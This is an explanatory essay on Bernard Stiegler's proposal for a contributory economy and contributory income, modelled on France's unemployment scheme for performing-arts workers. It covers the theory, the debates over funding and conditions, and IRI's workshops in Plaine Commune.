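# Bernard Stiegler's contributory economy and contributory income

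## Why did Stiegler separate work from employment?

The contributory economy is a proposal by the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) for sharing the savings from automation. Stiegler expected machines and software to take over most salaried jobs, and he believed industry had long ago removed the knowledge from many of them. He wanted society to pay people for time they spend learning, practising and passing on knowledge, through a conditional "contributory income" modelled on the French unemployment insurance rules for performing-arts and film workers. The proposal depends on a distinction between work (*travail*) and employment (*emploi*) that people rarely make in everyday speech.

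Stiegler came to economics from the philosophy of technology. He studied philosophy by correspondence while in prison for armed robbery from 1978 to 1983, and completed a doctorate under Jacques Derrida in 1993. He later directed the Institut national de l'audiovisuel, the French broadcasting archive. In 2005 he co-founded Ars Industrialis, a political and cultural association, and in 2006 he founded the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI) at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. He died in August 2020.

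### Knowledge outside the body

Stiegler held that human memory is never only in the brain. Ars Industrialis' *Vocabulary* lists engraved prehistoric bones, the printing press and the MP3 player among its supports. The theory comes from the phenomenologist Edmund Husserl, who distinguished what a listener retains from moment to moment while hearing a melody from what she recalls of it afterwards. The recollection changes how she hears the melody the next time. As Manche explains in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, Stiegler added a third kind of retention, the knowledge that earlier people have stored in objects. Later generations inherit this knowledge without having lived through the experience behind it. A society that changes its tools therefore also changes what its members can know.

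The change can be for better or worse. Stiegler's word for this is *pharmakon*, Greek for both remedy and poison, which he took from Derrida's reading of Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing will weaken the memory it is meant to help. Ars Industrialis gives the internet as a modern example, because it lets users take part but also harvests their data for targeted marketing. Nobody can therefore judge a technology from the device alone, because its effects depend so much on the habits, schools and rules around it. The association allowed that some technologies may be too toxic for any society to adopt, and asked whether nuclear power is one of them.

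Stiegler calls the poisonous outcome proletarianization. Anne Alombert and Michał Krzykawski explain how it happens in their lexicon for *Bifurcate* (2021), a collective volume Stiegler edited. Someone who knows how to do something puts that knowledge into a text, a tool or a program. Other people can then relearn it through practice, usually altering it as they do. If they never relearn it, they end up following procedures they can neither explain nor change. The term is Marx's, but Stiegler applies it to anyone who loses knowledge in this way, whatever they own or earn.

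### Three losses

Stiegler tied the process to three periods of capitalism, each of which added to the damage of the one before. The nineteenth-century factory took the worker's know-how. In a November 2009 lecture, Stiegler (2015, *L'avenir de la croissance*) contrasted the *ouvrier*, who has a skill, with the *prolétaire*, who has only labour power and tends the machine that has absorbed the skill. A weaver who could set up a loom, judge the cloth and correct a fault becomes an attendant who watches for a broken thread.

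In the twentieth century, consumers lost their knowledge of how to live. Ford made fewer than 20,000 cars in 1908 and, by Stiegler's figures, 250,000 a year by 1915. Output on that scale needed mass demand, which marketers created by shaping people's desires. Freud's nephew Edward Bernays pioneered this approach. People began to learn from advertising and broadcasting what they had once learned from parents and neighbours. Stiegler's examples of this knowledge, in an October 2011 interview with April, a French association that promotes free software, include making a *pot-au-feu* and bringing up children. A family that buys the branded stew may eat just as well, but it can no longer vary the recipe or teach it.

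In the twenty-first century, the loss of knowledge reaches people whose job is to think. Stiegler's favourite example was Alan Greenspan, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In Stiegler's retelling, Greenspan told Congress after the 2008 crash that no one understood the automated financial system any more. This is a weak example, because people can only lose knowledge they once had, and Greenspan may simply have been wrong about a system that no one had ever mastered. The engineers Stiegler taught at Compiègne fit the definition better. In the same interview, he complained that biological engineers no longer learned the history of evolutionary theory, so they could carry out operations without understanding the ideas behind them. These examples illustrate what Stiegler meant by proletarianization but not how far it has gone, because they neither measure the loss nor compare it with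 the new knowledge that machines also require.

### One programmer, two activities

If jobs no longer involve knowledge, then having a job is different from working. In an interview with Kyrou (2015) for the magazine *Society*, Stiegler described work as how a person develops by doing something he cares about, and employment as what brings in a wage. In *Demain, le temps des automates et le temps de la désautomatisation*, a text from about 2014, he gave examples of work that no employer had ordered, such as an amateur footballer training for Sunday's match and his own morning reading of philosophy. His example of employment was the Amazon warehouse, where a device directs the employee from task to task.

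A programmer is paid to maintain her company's invoicing system. She applies standard fixes to a list of faults, and another programmer with the same certificates could replace her tomorrow. At the end of the year she knows roughly what she knew at the start. This is employment in Stiegler's sense. In the evenings she uses the same programming language and basic skills to contribute to a free program for editing maps. She reads other people's code, proposes a better way of storing coastlines, defends it against criticism, rewrites it, and later helps a beginner understand it. This is work, because it has changed both her and the knowledge that the group shares.

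Suppose the company now starts paying her to improve the map program and leaves the method to her. She is then both employed and working. A volunteer who spends the evening pasting in standard corrections is unpaid and hardly working in Stiegler's sense. Employment is a relation to an employer and work is a quality of the activity, so a person can have both, either or neither. Stiegler often wrote as if the two were opposites, although he conceded that a few people still work in their jobs. Alombert and Krzykawski more carefully say that employment "tends" to lock people into standard behaviour.

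The distinction also implies that the employment that has lost the most knowledge should disappear first, because an engineer can write down a job that consists of applying procedures and hand it to a machine. Stiegler did not mourn this employment. Unlike the many writers who had announced the "end of work", he argued that work could begin again when employment ended. His collaborators went further and wrote in *Bifurcate* that work activities cannot be automated at all. This is probably wrong about what software can produce, but it is more convincing as a point about people, since a program that writes the coastline code does not give anyone the understanding they would gain by writing it.

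Free time does not turn into work by itself. Stiegler told Kyrou that France's 35-hour week had failed because people spent the extra hours consuming. He thought people needed a way to organise this time, and that programmers had already found one.

### Why free software was the model

Free software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute. It suits Stiegler's theory because the knowledge that goes into the machine stays open to anyone who wants to relearn it. He told April that it was an industrial model that reverses proletarianization. The word "industrial" mattered to him because he was not proposing a return to the craft workshop, and writing code for a large system means accepting strict technical constraints. Free software also blurs the line between producers and consumers, because a user can report a fault, fix it, and then join the people who maintain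 the program.

His second example was Wikipedia, where automation helps. He said it had 50 employees and 800,000 regular contributors, whose cooperation depends on "bots". These small programs take over routine tasks and leave people the work that requires knowledge.

Stiegler was less happy with the rest of the digital economy. Commercial platforms also depend on what their users contribute, but they make their money from advertising and lead people back to consumption. He told April that taking part does not by itself make someone a contributor. Manche adds a later doubt from the theorist McKenzie Wark, who had shared the enthusiasm for hackers but came to think that the dream of escaping the market had perhaps been too romantic. Free software also shows only that people will build complicated things together outside an employer's orders, not how they can support themselves while doing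 so. Stiegler needed a different model to answer that, the insurance scheme for performing-arts workers.

### The contributory economy

Stiegler's economic argument starts from demand. In the twentieth century, firms raised productivity and paid part of the gain to employees as wages, and employees bought the goods. Stiegler remarked that robots buy nothing except a little electricity, so if employment shrinks, someone else must be able to afford what robots make. Stiegler (2018) concluded that redistribution through employment was "itself doomed" and that labour productivity could no longer determine who gets what. The argument depends on the forecast that automation will destroy more jobs than it creates, which economists dispute.

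An unconditional cash payment would also sustain consumer spending, but Stiegler wanted more, because a society of consumers with enough money would still be losing its knowledge. In *Préface de Bernard Stiegler* (2015), written for a book by Michel Bauwens and Jean Lievens on peer-to-peer production, he argued that people must devote the time freed by automation to every kind of knowledge: how to live, how to make things and how to theorise. For Alombert and Krzykawski, an activity is contributory if people choose to take part in something that involves practising knowledge, and if they share that knowledge or pass it on to others. Markets and ordinary firms would continue alongside the contributory economy.

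France already had a small precedent for valuing work outside employment. In Stiegler's reading, family allowances have since the 1930s recognised the value of raising children, without which schools would have nobody to teach and employers nobody to hire. Economists call a benefit that reaches people who never paid for it a positive externality. Prices reflect such benefits poorly, especially those of knowledge. Scarcity raises the price of most goods, but a skill becomes more useful to a town as more people share it.

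### What "negentropy" adds

A contributory economy therefore needs another test of value, which Stiegler called negentropy. In physics, entropy measures the tendency of energy to disperse until it can no longer be used. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger observed that living things resist this for a time by drawing on their surroundings, and spoke of "negative entropy". Stiegler applied both terms to society. He considered something entropic if it makes people, places and habits more alike or uses up what they depend on, and negentropic if it creates organisation, variety and novelty. In his preface to Bauwens and Lievens, he maintained that only knowledge produces new negentropic possibilities.

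Suppose two garages charge the same for a repair. One swaps sealed parts according to the manufacturer's instructions, while the other mends the old part and teaches two local teenagers how to do it. By Stiegler's test, the second is better because it saves metal and spreads skill. The test uses a single concept to account for both environmental damage and the loss of knowledge, which can't be done with price alone.

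As a quantity, however, negentropy is literal only for physical processes, where one can measure the fuel burned. Applied to cooking, car repair or culture, it is an awkward analogy, because diversity raises entropy in Claude Shannon's information theory, whereas Stiegler uses "entropy" for what diversity opposes. Shannon's entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the share of cases taking a given form. If every household in a street cooks the same dish, H is zero. If four dishes are equally common, H is 2 bits. Alombert and Krzykawski acknowledge that Shannon's entropy describes a quite different process from entropy in physics. *Bifurcate* also admits that its approach presupposes a model for quantifying social negentropy, and it calls for new indicators. Until those exist, calling an activity negentropic is a judgement that people will have to argue case by case.

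### From the crash of 2008 to *Bifurcate*

Stiegler developed the parts of this argument at different times. Manche traces "proletarianization" in his books to the third volume of *Technics and Time* (2001), his main philosophical work. The economic part came after the financial crash. In 2009 he published *Pour en finir avec la mécroissance*, on growth that has turned harmful, with Christian Fauré and Alain Giffard. He also published *Pour une nouvelle critique de l'économie politique* that year, and its English edition added an essay on the contributory economy in 2010. His lecture that November starts from the exhaustion of the consumer model and gives a prominent place to Ford and Bernays.

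By about 2014, robots and job losses had become central to Stiegler's argument. He made the case at length in *L'emploi est mort, vive le travail !* ("Employment is dead, long live work!"), a conversation with Ariel Kyrou, and in *Automatic Society*, both published in 2015. *Bifurcate* came out in French in June 2020, and Stiegler had about two dozen co-writers, according to *Mécréance and the exhaustion of certainty*. The book recast the contributory economy as a response to ecological crisis, intended to fight entropy and to be tried in local territories.

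Stiegler borrowed much of the basis for this distinction from other thinkers. The social philosopher André Gorz had argued in the 1980s that industrial society turned work from something people do into something they have, a job. *Energia, praca i walka z entropią*, a Polish article on energy and work, presents Stiegler as updating Gorz's analysis. Stiegler also took the image of pollination from the economist Yann Moulier-Boutang. Bees make honey, which has a price, but they create more value by pollinating plants. Moulier-Boutang thought that human knowledge and cooperation also enrich an economy in ways that have no price.

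Stiegler disagreed with both about "immaterial" labour, the idea that value now comes more from knowledge, communication and cooperation than from handling things. In a 2008 book of interviews, he answered that information always needs a device to carry it, and that industry has to mass-produce those devices. He preferred the word "hypermaterial", meaning that matter and form can no longer be told apart. The disagreement matters in practice because, if knowledge didn't depend on equipment, people might escape their employers' control simply by cooperating online, as some of the writers around Moulier-Boutang hoped. But if it always depends on servers, software and screens, whoever designs and owns these can use them to spread knowledge or to erode it. Manche, otherwise a severe critic, grants that this view kept Stiegler from believing that technology would free labour by itself.

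## How would a contributory income work?

Since the 1930s, French film crews have lived on a mix of short contracts and benefits. Stiegler wanted a contributory income to gradually extend this arrangement to the rest of society.

### The intermittence scheme

A film needs electricians, camera operators and set builders for only a few weeks. In 1936 the French film industry's unions and employers created a status for technicians and managers who worked for many employers in turn, with a fund that paid them between jobs. Landau (2016), in *Le régime des intermittents du spectacle, un modèle porteur*, recalls that the industry regarded short contracts as normal and that permanent staff earned 30% less than the union minimum. Until the 1980s the benefit depended on the minimum rate for the post, so a famous camera operator received the same as a beginner. In the 1960s the scheme became part of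 national unemployment insurance, under annexes 8 (technicians) and 10 (artists) of its rules.

Employers and unions jointly run French unemployment insurance through Unédic. Unédic's *Allocataires après un CDD d'intermittent du spectacle* (2026) gives the current rules, which require 507 hours of paid work in twelve months, or about fourteen and a half weeks at 35 hours a week. Anyone who reaches that total can draw benefits for up to twelve months from the end of the contract that completed it. The "anniversary date" falls one year after that contract ends, and the worker then needs another 507 hours to start a new claim. Between 2003 and 2016 there was no anniversary date, and benefits lasted only eight months.

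The daily benefit has one part that rises with wages, one that rises with hours, and a flat part. With the January 2022 amounts in Unédic's *L'indemnisation des intermittents du spectacle* (2022), a technician who had earned W euros over H hours received, in euros a day:

31.36 × (0.42 × W ÷ 5,000 + 0.26 × H ÷ 507 + 0.40)

This holds up to €14,400 and 720 hours, after which each extra euro or hour counts for much less. A worker who earns €20 an hour for 507 hours makes €10,140 and qualifies for a benefit of €47.41 a day. If she then works 40 hours in a month, she loses seven days of benefit (40 ÷ 8 × 1.4). Over 30 days, she collects 23 days of benefit, about €1,090, on top of €800 in wages, before deductions and ignoring waiting periods. Artists, who earn less on average, get a larger flat part in their benefit.

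At the end of 2024 the scheme covered 138,000 people, 4% of all claimants. According to Unédic, those who received benefit got an average of €1,150 a month after deductions. Few of the 138,000 are unemployed in the everyday sense, since 82% of them do some paid work in a typical month. In a normal year, benefit makes up 42% of their income and wages make up the rest.

### Paying for the time between contracts

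Most unemployment insurance supports people while they look for their next job. Antonella Corsani and Maurizio Lazzarato interpreted the performers' scheme differently in *Intermittents et précaires* (2008). As Landau summarises their argument, the scheme gives people free time to acquire knowledge, on condition that they later use it in a job. An actor learns a part, a musician practises, and a sound engineer tries out new equipment before anyone hires her to use it. Stiegler adopted this interpretation because the scheme provided a way to pay people, which free software lacked.

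This is an interpretation of the scheme rather than its legal purpose. The rules count hours of employment and, up to a limit, training, and no official checks whether a dancer practises between jobs. She practises because she wants a company to hire her. In IRI's 2017/2018 report, Landau, then its chair, acknowledged that the 507 hours serve, in a way, as the certificate that the practice took place. This method is cheap to run and nobody has to be monitored, but employers ultimately decide which knowledge counts, so Stiegler's version had to change the employers.

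### The contributory cycle

The design appears in IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2017/2018*, which covers the early years of the institute's programme in Plaine Commune, a group of towns north of Paris. A person first receives the contributory income during a period of "capacitation", when she develops her capacities with others through practice. The word is adapted from the economist Amartya Sen's "capabilities", the real possibilities people have to choose how they live. IRI contrasts capacitation with training, in which someone acquires skills that a job description has fixed in advance. The person then takes a temporary waged job in an organisation accredited as contributory, where she uses what she has learned. The job renews her right to the income, and the cycle starts again.

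Clément Morlat, the economist on IRI's team, insisted that the two phases could not be separated. In his view, the contributor works full time throughout, and only the source of her pay changes. He also wanted people to move between activities, because an employer gains from someone who has seen how other organisations deal with a problem.

To be accredited, an organisation would have to bring the area a lasting social, environmental or economic benefit and offer jobs that involve practising knowledge. Assemblies of residents would debate the cases on a dedicated online platform and decide them with advice from researchers, businesses and elected officials. *Journée d'étude sur l'avenir du travail*, the programme of a study day IRI held with the live-performance industry in January 2016, lists other judges IRI was considering at the time: the state, local authorities, trusted bodies in each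 trade, and peers, as in academic research. A residents' assembly is better placed than a trade body to judge whether a neighbourhood wants a garage, but a trade body could tell whether the mechanic had learned anything. By choosing assemblies, IRI put the main check on the employer and left open who would judge what each person had learned.

The assemblies would also need a basis for their judgements, so Morlat proposed social, economic and environmental accounts, kept in words and non-monetary quantities alongside the usual accounts in euros. These would record what knowledge people in the area can draw on and how they produce it. In his example, a construction firm invites residents, the council and a health organisation to discuss local problems, and together they learn about indoor air quality. The health organisation tells a social landlord who was not at the discussions, and the landlord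 changes how it looks after its flats. Regional bodies adjust their renovation policies, and the firm wins contracts as a result.

The accounts would add information, because a profit figure would leave out most of this chain. But the example has no unit of measurement and no threshold, so it doesn't show how much new knowledge about air quality would earn a firm its accreditation. IRI expected residents and organisations to devise the indicators themselves on the platform.

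### A street mechanic's year

In Stains and Aubervilliers, two of the Plaine Commune towns, mechanics repair cars at the kerb. Laure Péronnin and Marion Lugagne Delpon, of the business school HEC, described the trade for IRI. The mechanics charge far less than a garage and take on small jobs that garages avoid. They also work for cash, sometimes with parts of doubtful origin, and neighbours complain about the oil on the ground. Anne Alombert used the mechanics to illustrate the cycle of contributory income. They would receive the income while developing their knowledge in a club or a workers' cooperative, for instance by learning to repair electric motors. In return they would take temporary jobs useful to the area, such as teaching mechanics to other residents, and an anthropologist or economist would follow the process.

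Alombert gave no amounts, so the following figures are illustrative. From January to August, a mechanic learns about electric motors at the club and receives €1,150 a month, the performers' average, for a total of €9,200. From September to December, an accredited cooperative garage employs him for 130 hours a month at a take-home rate of €12 an hour, so he works 520 hours and earns €6,240. His income for the year is €15,440, or nearly €1,290 a month. If the threshold is 507 hours, as it is for performers, he exceeds it by 13 hours and can return to the club in January.

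If the garage runs out of work at the end of November, he has 390 hours and loses his right to the income through no fault of his own. A performer with 338 to 506 hours can draw benefit for up to six more months while making up the missing hours, but only after five years in the scheme or five earlier claims, so a newcomer would not qualify.

IRI's account of the cycle does not specify the level of the income, the length of either phase or the number of qualifying hours. Landau wanted residents, businesses and public bodies to negotiate these terms locally, outside any crisis. That suits a proposal about local knowledge, but no one can yet say whether the income would be enough to live on or what it would cost.

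### Who would pay

In IRI's design, the accredited employer pays the wage, and all the organisations that have joined the local scheme share the cost of the contributory income. A new body would collect and distribute the money. IRI had not decided whether this body should be a fund, an agency, a cooperative or a mutual society. Parliament would have to authorise an exception to existing law before the income could be paid.

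Contributions from the mechanic's wages would cover only a small part of his contributory income. He earns roughly €8,000 over the year before deductions. In 2022, employers and employees together paid contributions of 11.95% on most of the performers' short contracts. The same rate would raise about €960 from his job, while his contributory income costs the fund €9,200. Morlat hoped that organisations would make up the difference because they gain from the knowledge that others create. But they might not, because they can gain from it without contributing, as the landlord in his own example did when he learned about indoor air.

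A tax would avoid this problem, and the programme of the 2016 study day leans towards this option. It argues that capacitation is a collective investment like schooling, which France does not fund from payroll contributions. It suggests redirecting employment subsidies and finding new taxes linked to automation, alongside company contributions and voluntary payments from workers who want larger entitlements. Tax funding fits Stiegler's premises better, because contributions on wages would shrink along with employment. IRI gave no figures for any of these sources.

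The performers' scheme already depends on outside money. In 2019 it spent €1.4 billion and took in €400 million, according to Unédic. Medef, the main employers' federation, has long cited this deficit. Landau suspected that Medef really objected to the scheme because it lets people work part of the year without a boss and gives temp agencies no cut. He noted that in the 1980s Medef's predecessor wanted to move performers onto the rules for agency workers. He may be right, but the deficit is real. The deficit is also partly a result of how insurance is meant to work, since people in stable jobs pay for those in unstable ones. Extending the scheme to everyone would leave far fewer people outside it to help pay.

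The wider unemployment insurance fund is also under strain. Charcosset (2026) reports in *Chômage : blocage patronal sur les allocations, 2,7 millions de Français pénalisés* that French unemployment benefits were frozen on 1 July 2026 for the first time in ten years. The unions had asked for a 2.41% rise to match inflation, but the employers pointed to the fund's €62 billion debt, and Unédic's board split evenly.

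### Basic income and the wage for life

The two rivals to Stiegler's proposal on the French left were an unconditional basic income and the "wage for life" of the sociologist Bernard Friot. Friot wants every adult to hold a personal qualification as a political right, with a wage attached to it that no employer can take away.

| | Contributory income | Unconditional basic income | Wage for life |
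|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | People who alternate capacitation with accredited jobs | Everyone | Every adult |
| What sets the amount | Local negotiation | One rate for all | The person's qualification |
| How someone can lose it | By not finding enough accredited work | They cannot | They cannot |

The case for a basic income came partly from Stiegler's circle. Ariel Kyrou, his interviewer, and Yann Moulier Boutang, from whom Stiegler took the image of pollination, wanted an income that was both unconditional and large enough to live on. In *Les clés d'un nouveau modèle social*, Kyrou and Moulier Boutang (2017) present it as a way to build a contributory society, which was also Stiegler's goal. Landau describes a related argument from theorists of the free software movement. If a program or an idea comes from thousands of people, nobody can work out what each of them added, so society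 should pay everyone a dividend. IRI's design avoids part of this difficulty because it accredits organisations without pricing each person's contribution, though someone still has to decide which organisations deserve accreditation.

Supporters of the wage for life objected on different grounds. In a text published by the Collectif des associations citoyennes (2017), a network of French voluntary associations, one supporter describes the contributory income as an account that people must keep recharging by proving their worth on the market. The same supporter complains that its advocates hardly ever mention ownership, although database owners profit whenever someone collaborates through their databases. The remark about recharging is fair, but the one about the market is less so, because Morlat expressly allowed for activities that lose money but benefit the area. IRI wanted the platform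 and its data to be common property, but it left the ownership of the participating companies unchanged.

Stiegler accepted an unconditional minimum income, enough for subsistence, and saw the contributory income as an addition to it. The contributory income was also described at the 2016 study day as a complement to universal income. Stiegler therefore disagreed with supporters of basic income about what people should receive above the minimum, and on what terms.

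### The dispute over conditions

André Gorz first wanted to shorten working hours and pay people a "second cheque" alongside their wages. He later decided that a guaranteed income must be unconditional, because requiring an activity in exchange for payment turns that activity into a commodity.

Another of Alombert's examples shows what he was worried about. Mothers would receive the income while they studied, with child psychiatrists and nutritionists, how to raise small children in a home full of screens. In return, they would later lead groups for other mothers at public clinics. A woman who reads to her daughter because they both enjoy it might begin to do so with the next contract in mind. The design weakens this objection somewhat, because the fund pays for a period of time rather than for each activity. But she can renew her income only through an accredited job, which gives her a reason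 to favour what accredited employers want.

Stiegler feared the opposite danger, that the market would capture unconditional free time, as he thought it had after France introduced the 35-hour week. The shorter week gave people time without giving them clubs, workshops or teachers, so if it failed, that may only show that people also need somewhere to go. A mechanics' club could just as well admit people who live on a basic income. Making the income conditional adds pressure to turn up and a job in which to use the knowledge. IRI had no evidence that this pressure would produce learning rather than just attendance.

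Solange Manche argues in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* that recipients could never be sure of their monthly income, because it would depend on how many different tasks they managed to combine. The performers' scheme partly solves this problem with an anniversary date that lets people plan up to a year ahead and a benefit that falls by a known amount when they work. A contributory income could adopt both rules.

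Her point about self-exploitation is harder to answer. Stiegler never mentioned a limit on how much people should work, and he regarded regaining knowledge as a duty as well as a right. The performers' rules cap the total of wages and benefit (at €4,045 a month in January 2022), but they can't limit how long a violinist practises. Morlat's description of the contributor as a full-time worker suggests that somebody would at least have to define full time.

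Manche also asks what would happen to people who are not agile enough for such a life. Stiegler's answer was the unconditional minimum, which would keep them from destitution but leave them poorer than their neighbours. IRI wants people to keep moving between activities, which makes the problem worse. A man who has repaired the same kind of engine superbly for twenty years has plenty of knowledge in Stiegler's sense but might still struggle to qualify for the contributory income.

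Performers already live with this kind of insecurity. In 2024, 305,000 people worked under the scheme's contracts, according to *L'emploi intermittent dans le spectacle au cours de l'année 2024* (2025) from France Travail, the public employment service, and a third of them had only one or two contracts all year. The rules can also push people back towards the permanent employment that Stiegler wanted to leave behind. Since April 2025, according to France Travail minutes (2025), a performer or technician who refuses two permanent contracts within twelve months has counted as voluntarily unemployed, which normally rules out benefit.

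The worst test came in 2020, when the pandemic closed theatres and concert halls and many performers could not reach 507 hours. The government extended their benefits to the end of 2021. The extension and the fall in activity together cost the fund about €1 billion more than two normal years. In October 2021, Unédic found that 19% of the people whose benefits had been extended still had too few hours to qualify even under the catch-up rule. The government could suspend the condition because everyone expected the theatres to reopen. Stiegler expected employment to keep shrinking. If it did, a contributory income would depend on accredited employers creating jobs while other employers were cutting them.

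## What was tried in Plaine Commune, and what came of it?

Plaine Commune is a group of towns with more than 400,000 residents on the northern edge of Paris, in Seine-Saint-Denis, the poorest department in mainland France. IRI went there in 2016 to prepare Stiegler's programme, a ten-year trial of the contributory economy. It started workshops on children's screen use, town planning and cooking, but nobody appears to have received a contributory income.

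### The ministers' letter

On 5 May 2016, Patrick Braouezec, the president of Plaine Commune, received a letter from three members of the French government: Emmanuel Macron (economy), Thierry Mandon (higher education and research) and Jean-Vincent Placé (state reform). The government gave a mandate to Plaine Commune, IRI, Ars Industrialis and the Maison des Sciences de l'Homme Paris Nord, a social science research centre. According to IRI, they were to create the conditions for an experiment with the telecoms company Orange, the software company Dassault Systèmes and any other industrial partners they could find.

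In November 2016, the research centre, IRI and Université Paris 8 set up a research chair. Its lawyers, economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists were to work with residents, associations, firms and councillors. They spent 2017 on a field survey. The programme never had a single budget; each project had its own grants, which IRI combined where it could.

### From field survey to accreditation

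IRI planned five steps from a local problem to a paid contributory job. The first was a survey, in which researchers looked for knowledge that people already practised and for problems the area would soon face. They studied street cooking, street mechanics, caretakers and housing. Sometimes residents brought them a problem. At other times the researchers offered their own diagnosis, because they thought a survey should also give people ideas for making sense of their situation. This weakens the survey as evidence, since a resident who has just heard that automation destroys knowledge may well describe her own job that way.

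The second step was a capacitation workshop. One or two committed local people would define the problem together with IRI, work out whose knowledge they needed and recruit the other members. In the third step, the group would write a scenario showing how its activity could alternate between supported learning and paid jobs. The fourth step was accreditation, based on indicators of the knowledge produced, and the fifth was to put the results into accounts.

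The accounts were meant to show organisations why they should pay. In its report on 2019, IRI gives the example of insulating homes. If more people in the area know how to do it, builders get work, tenants spend less on heating, owners can charge more and the energy supplier has fewer unpaid bills. IRI began an online library of the indicators that local organisations already used, so that each could see what it gained from the others.

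IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2022* (2022) no longer treats accounting as a separate step, and the method ends with accreditation. In that version, the workshop's members were to decide the indicators in consultation with others in the area. By 2025 IRI had given the task to an unspecified "territorial body". This is a better arrangement, because people should not set the indicators that their own income depends on.

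### The bid that failed

The 2018 plan relied on state innovation funding and on the building works for the 2024 Olympics. Plaine Commune applied for the funding in April 2019 through a national programme, Territoires d'innovation, but the bid failed. According to IRI, the bid was ineligible because it had too little co-financing and investment, and because Plaine Commune was not committed enough to IRI's proposals and methods.

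This is one partner's account of another's shortcomings. Even so, the lack of co-financing is a bad sign for the contributory income, which was to depend on local organisations paying into a common fund. These organisations had not contributed enough even when their money might have brought in a state grant.

After the failure, IRI still described the programme as preparatory, with the income to follow "in time". It extended its work to the rest of Seine-Saint-Denis, beginning with schools. Stiegler died the next year. The workshops went ahead without the income they were designed to lead to.

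### The contributory clinic

The longest-running workshop began with a request from Marie-Claude Bossière, a child psychiatrist in Seine-Saint-Denis who was worried about how much time very young children spent in front of screens. Since 2017, parents, health staff and researchers have met at the Pierre Sémard centre, a public clinic for mothers and small children in Saint-Denis. Bossière directs the work with Maël Montévil, a theoretical biologist. They drew on mutual-aid groups and on institutional psychotherapy, a French tradition that treats the life of the group as part of the cure. The workshop met sixteen times in 2022 and fourteen in 2025.

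In 2022, IRI and the town of Saint-Denis turned the clinic's method into a course called *Raisonnons nos écrans* (roughly, "Let's be sensible about screens"), funded by the government's mission against addiction. In each cycle of nine sessions, participants examine their own phone habits, learn how apps hold people's attention and how small children develop, and use techniques from psychodrama to explore how they behave around screens. The nursery and clinic staff then work out what to do differently with families.

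Six cycles reached 89 people (55 professionals and 34 parents), according to IRI's *Rapport d’activités 2025* (2025). Beforehand, 65% of the health professionals and 80% of the families said they did not know enough to deal with the subject. Afterwards, 90% of all participants felt sufficiently equipped, up from about 29% if everyone answered. Participants also reported less screen time at home and more consistent family rules.

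These figures are participants' own judgements. They suggest that the course gave people confidence, which matters because nursery staff had told IRI they did not feel entitled to raise the subject with parents. They don't show whether any child talked earlier or slept better. In June 2025, a ministerial order banned screens for under-threes in all childcare settings, which IRI believes vindicated the clinic. The ban suggests that the government shared Bossière's concern, but it is no evidence that workshops change what happens at home.

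General practitioners in Saint-Denis, the local hospital and the town have designed a better test, a study called EPURE, with IRI and a parents' association as partners. It is to involve 290 families whose children are under three and spend too much time with screens. The parents will watch a video and then attend two small workshops led by other parents, which is meant to show whether this reduces the children's exposure to screens. When IRI wrote its report on 2025, it was still finalising an agreement with the hospital that is to run until 2027.

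The parents' association, En Veille, is the closest the programme has come to the contributory cycle. Parents who had taken the course founded it in July 2024, and they now run sessions for other parents in French, Arabic and English. They learned something with others and passed it on, as Stiegler hoped contributors would. In 2022, IRI wanted "ambassador" for sensible screen use to become an occupation, and it wrote that parents at the clinic "should" receive a contributory income, under a law that did not yet exist. IRI still wrote "should" in its report on 2025.

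So some parents were willing to do all this without the income. Perhaps they didn't need it, or perhaps only parents who could spare the time came. Thirty-four parents in four years are too few to tell.

### Redesigning the neighbourhood in Minetest

The second large workshop took place in schools. Since the 2020–21 school year, pupils have redesigned parts of their own area in Minetest (now called Luanti), a free-software block-building game much like Minecraft. Volunteer teachers run the project with architects, planners and technicians, who visit each school three to six times a year. They planned for pupils to start with their own playground, move on to a nearby public space, and finish with the Olympic athletes' village, which was due to become a residential district.

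The pupils first choose pictures of imaginary places from films, comics or books and explain what attracts them. They then lay symbols on an aerial photograph of the site and argue about where things should go. Next, they build a model in the game Minetest, prepare a presentation and lead residents, councillors and planners on a virtual walk through the model. Finally, a small group picks out the ideas that could go into the real project, given its budget and technical limits. At La Courneuve, lycée pupils proposed making the neighbourhood more welcoming to women and creating a "park of cultures".

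IRI listed 22 classroom sessions in the 2022–23 school year. The project has since moved beyond Plaine Commune. In 2025, pupils in Clichy-sous-Bois, in the east of the department, worked on a rainwater basin and presented their ideas to the public developer. The European Union's Erasmus+ programme agreed in early 2026 to fund a version for public consultations.

Measuring what pupils learn has taken longer. IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2024* (2024) includes an analysis of the knowledge the pupils developed. In 2025, IRI helped design self-assessment tools for learners and teachers in Pulse-Art, a European project on arts education, and the partners were still revising the tools in 2026. A simpler test would be to count how many of the pupils' ideas planners have built.

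The project fits Stiegler's idea of work well, because pupils learn to use a tool they can also change and have to defend their choices to others. But it cannot test a contributory income, because pupils have to be at school anyway and nobody is proposing to pay them.

### Mechanics and kitchens

The street mechanics might have provided a real test, since they already earned a living from what they knew. Greater Paris was planning to ban petrol and diesel cars, which threatened their trade, so IRI proposed an academy of mechanics where they could learn to convert such cars to electric power. In 2019, when the academy was still a proposal, IRI worked on a study of these conversions and another on a "mobility hub", the second of which also looked at bicycle couriers. When IRI gave examples of its current workshops in 2022 and 2025, it named the clinic, the Minetest project and the kitchens,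 but not the mechanics.

The kitchens follow a model that has existed in Quebec since the 1980s. A small group plans meals, shops together, cooks in quantity and takes the food home. IRI tried the idea in 2022, mainly for people on small budgets or food aid. It also worked on a digital tool that shows how changing an ingredient affects a recipe's nutritional score. Between January 2024 and the end of the project in 2025, IRI counted 22 kitchens, 128 participants and nearly 1,000 portions costing between €0.70 and €2 each.

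IRI adds that the orders for these portions brought local suppliers 8,000 ecos, units of a local currency worth one euro each. But 1,000 portions at €2 would have cost only €2,000, so either the orders included much besides the ingredients or one of the numbers is wrong.

### The ECO project

The eco, a proposed local currency, was the closest that IRI came to paying anyone for contributing. On 3 May 2022, IRI, the planning agency Odyssée and the companies EGREEN and Atos won a contract from Solideo, the public body that built the Olympic venues. Solideo wanted residents to eat, travel and live in greener ways. IRI proposed to reward them in ecos, and presented this as an extension of the principle of contributory income.

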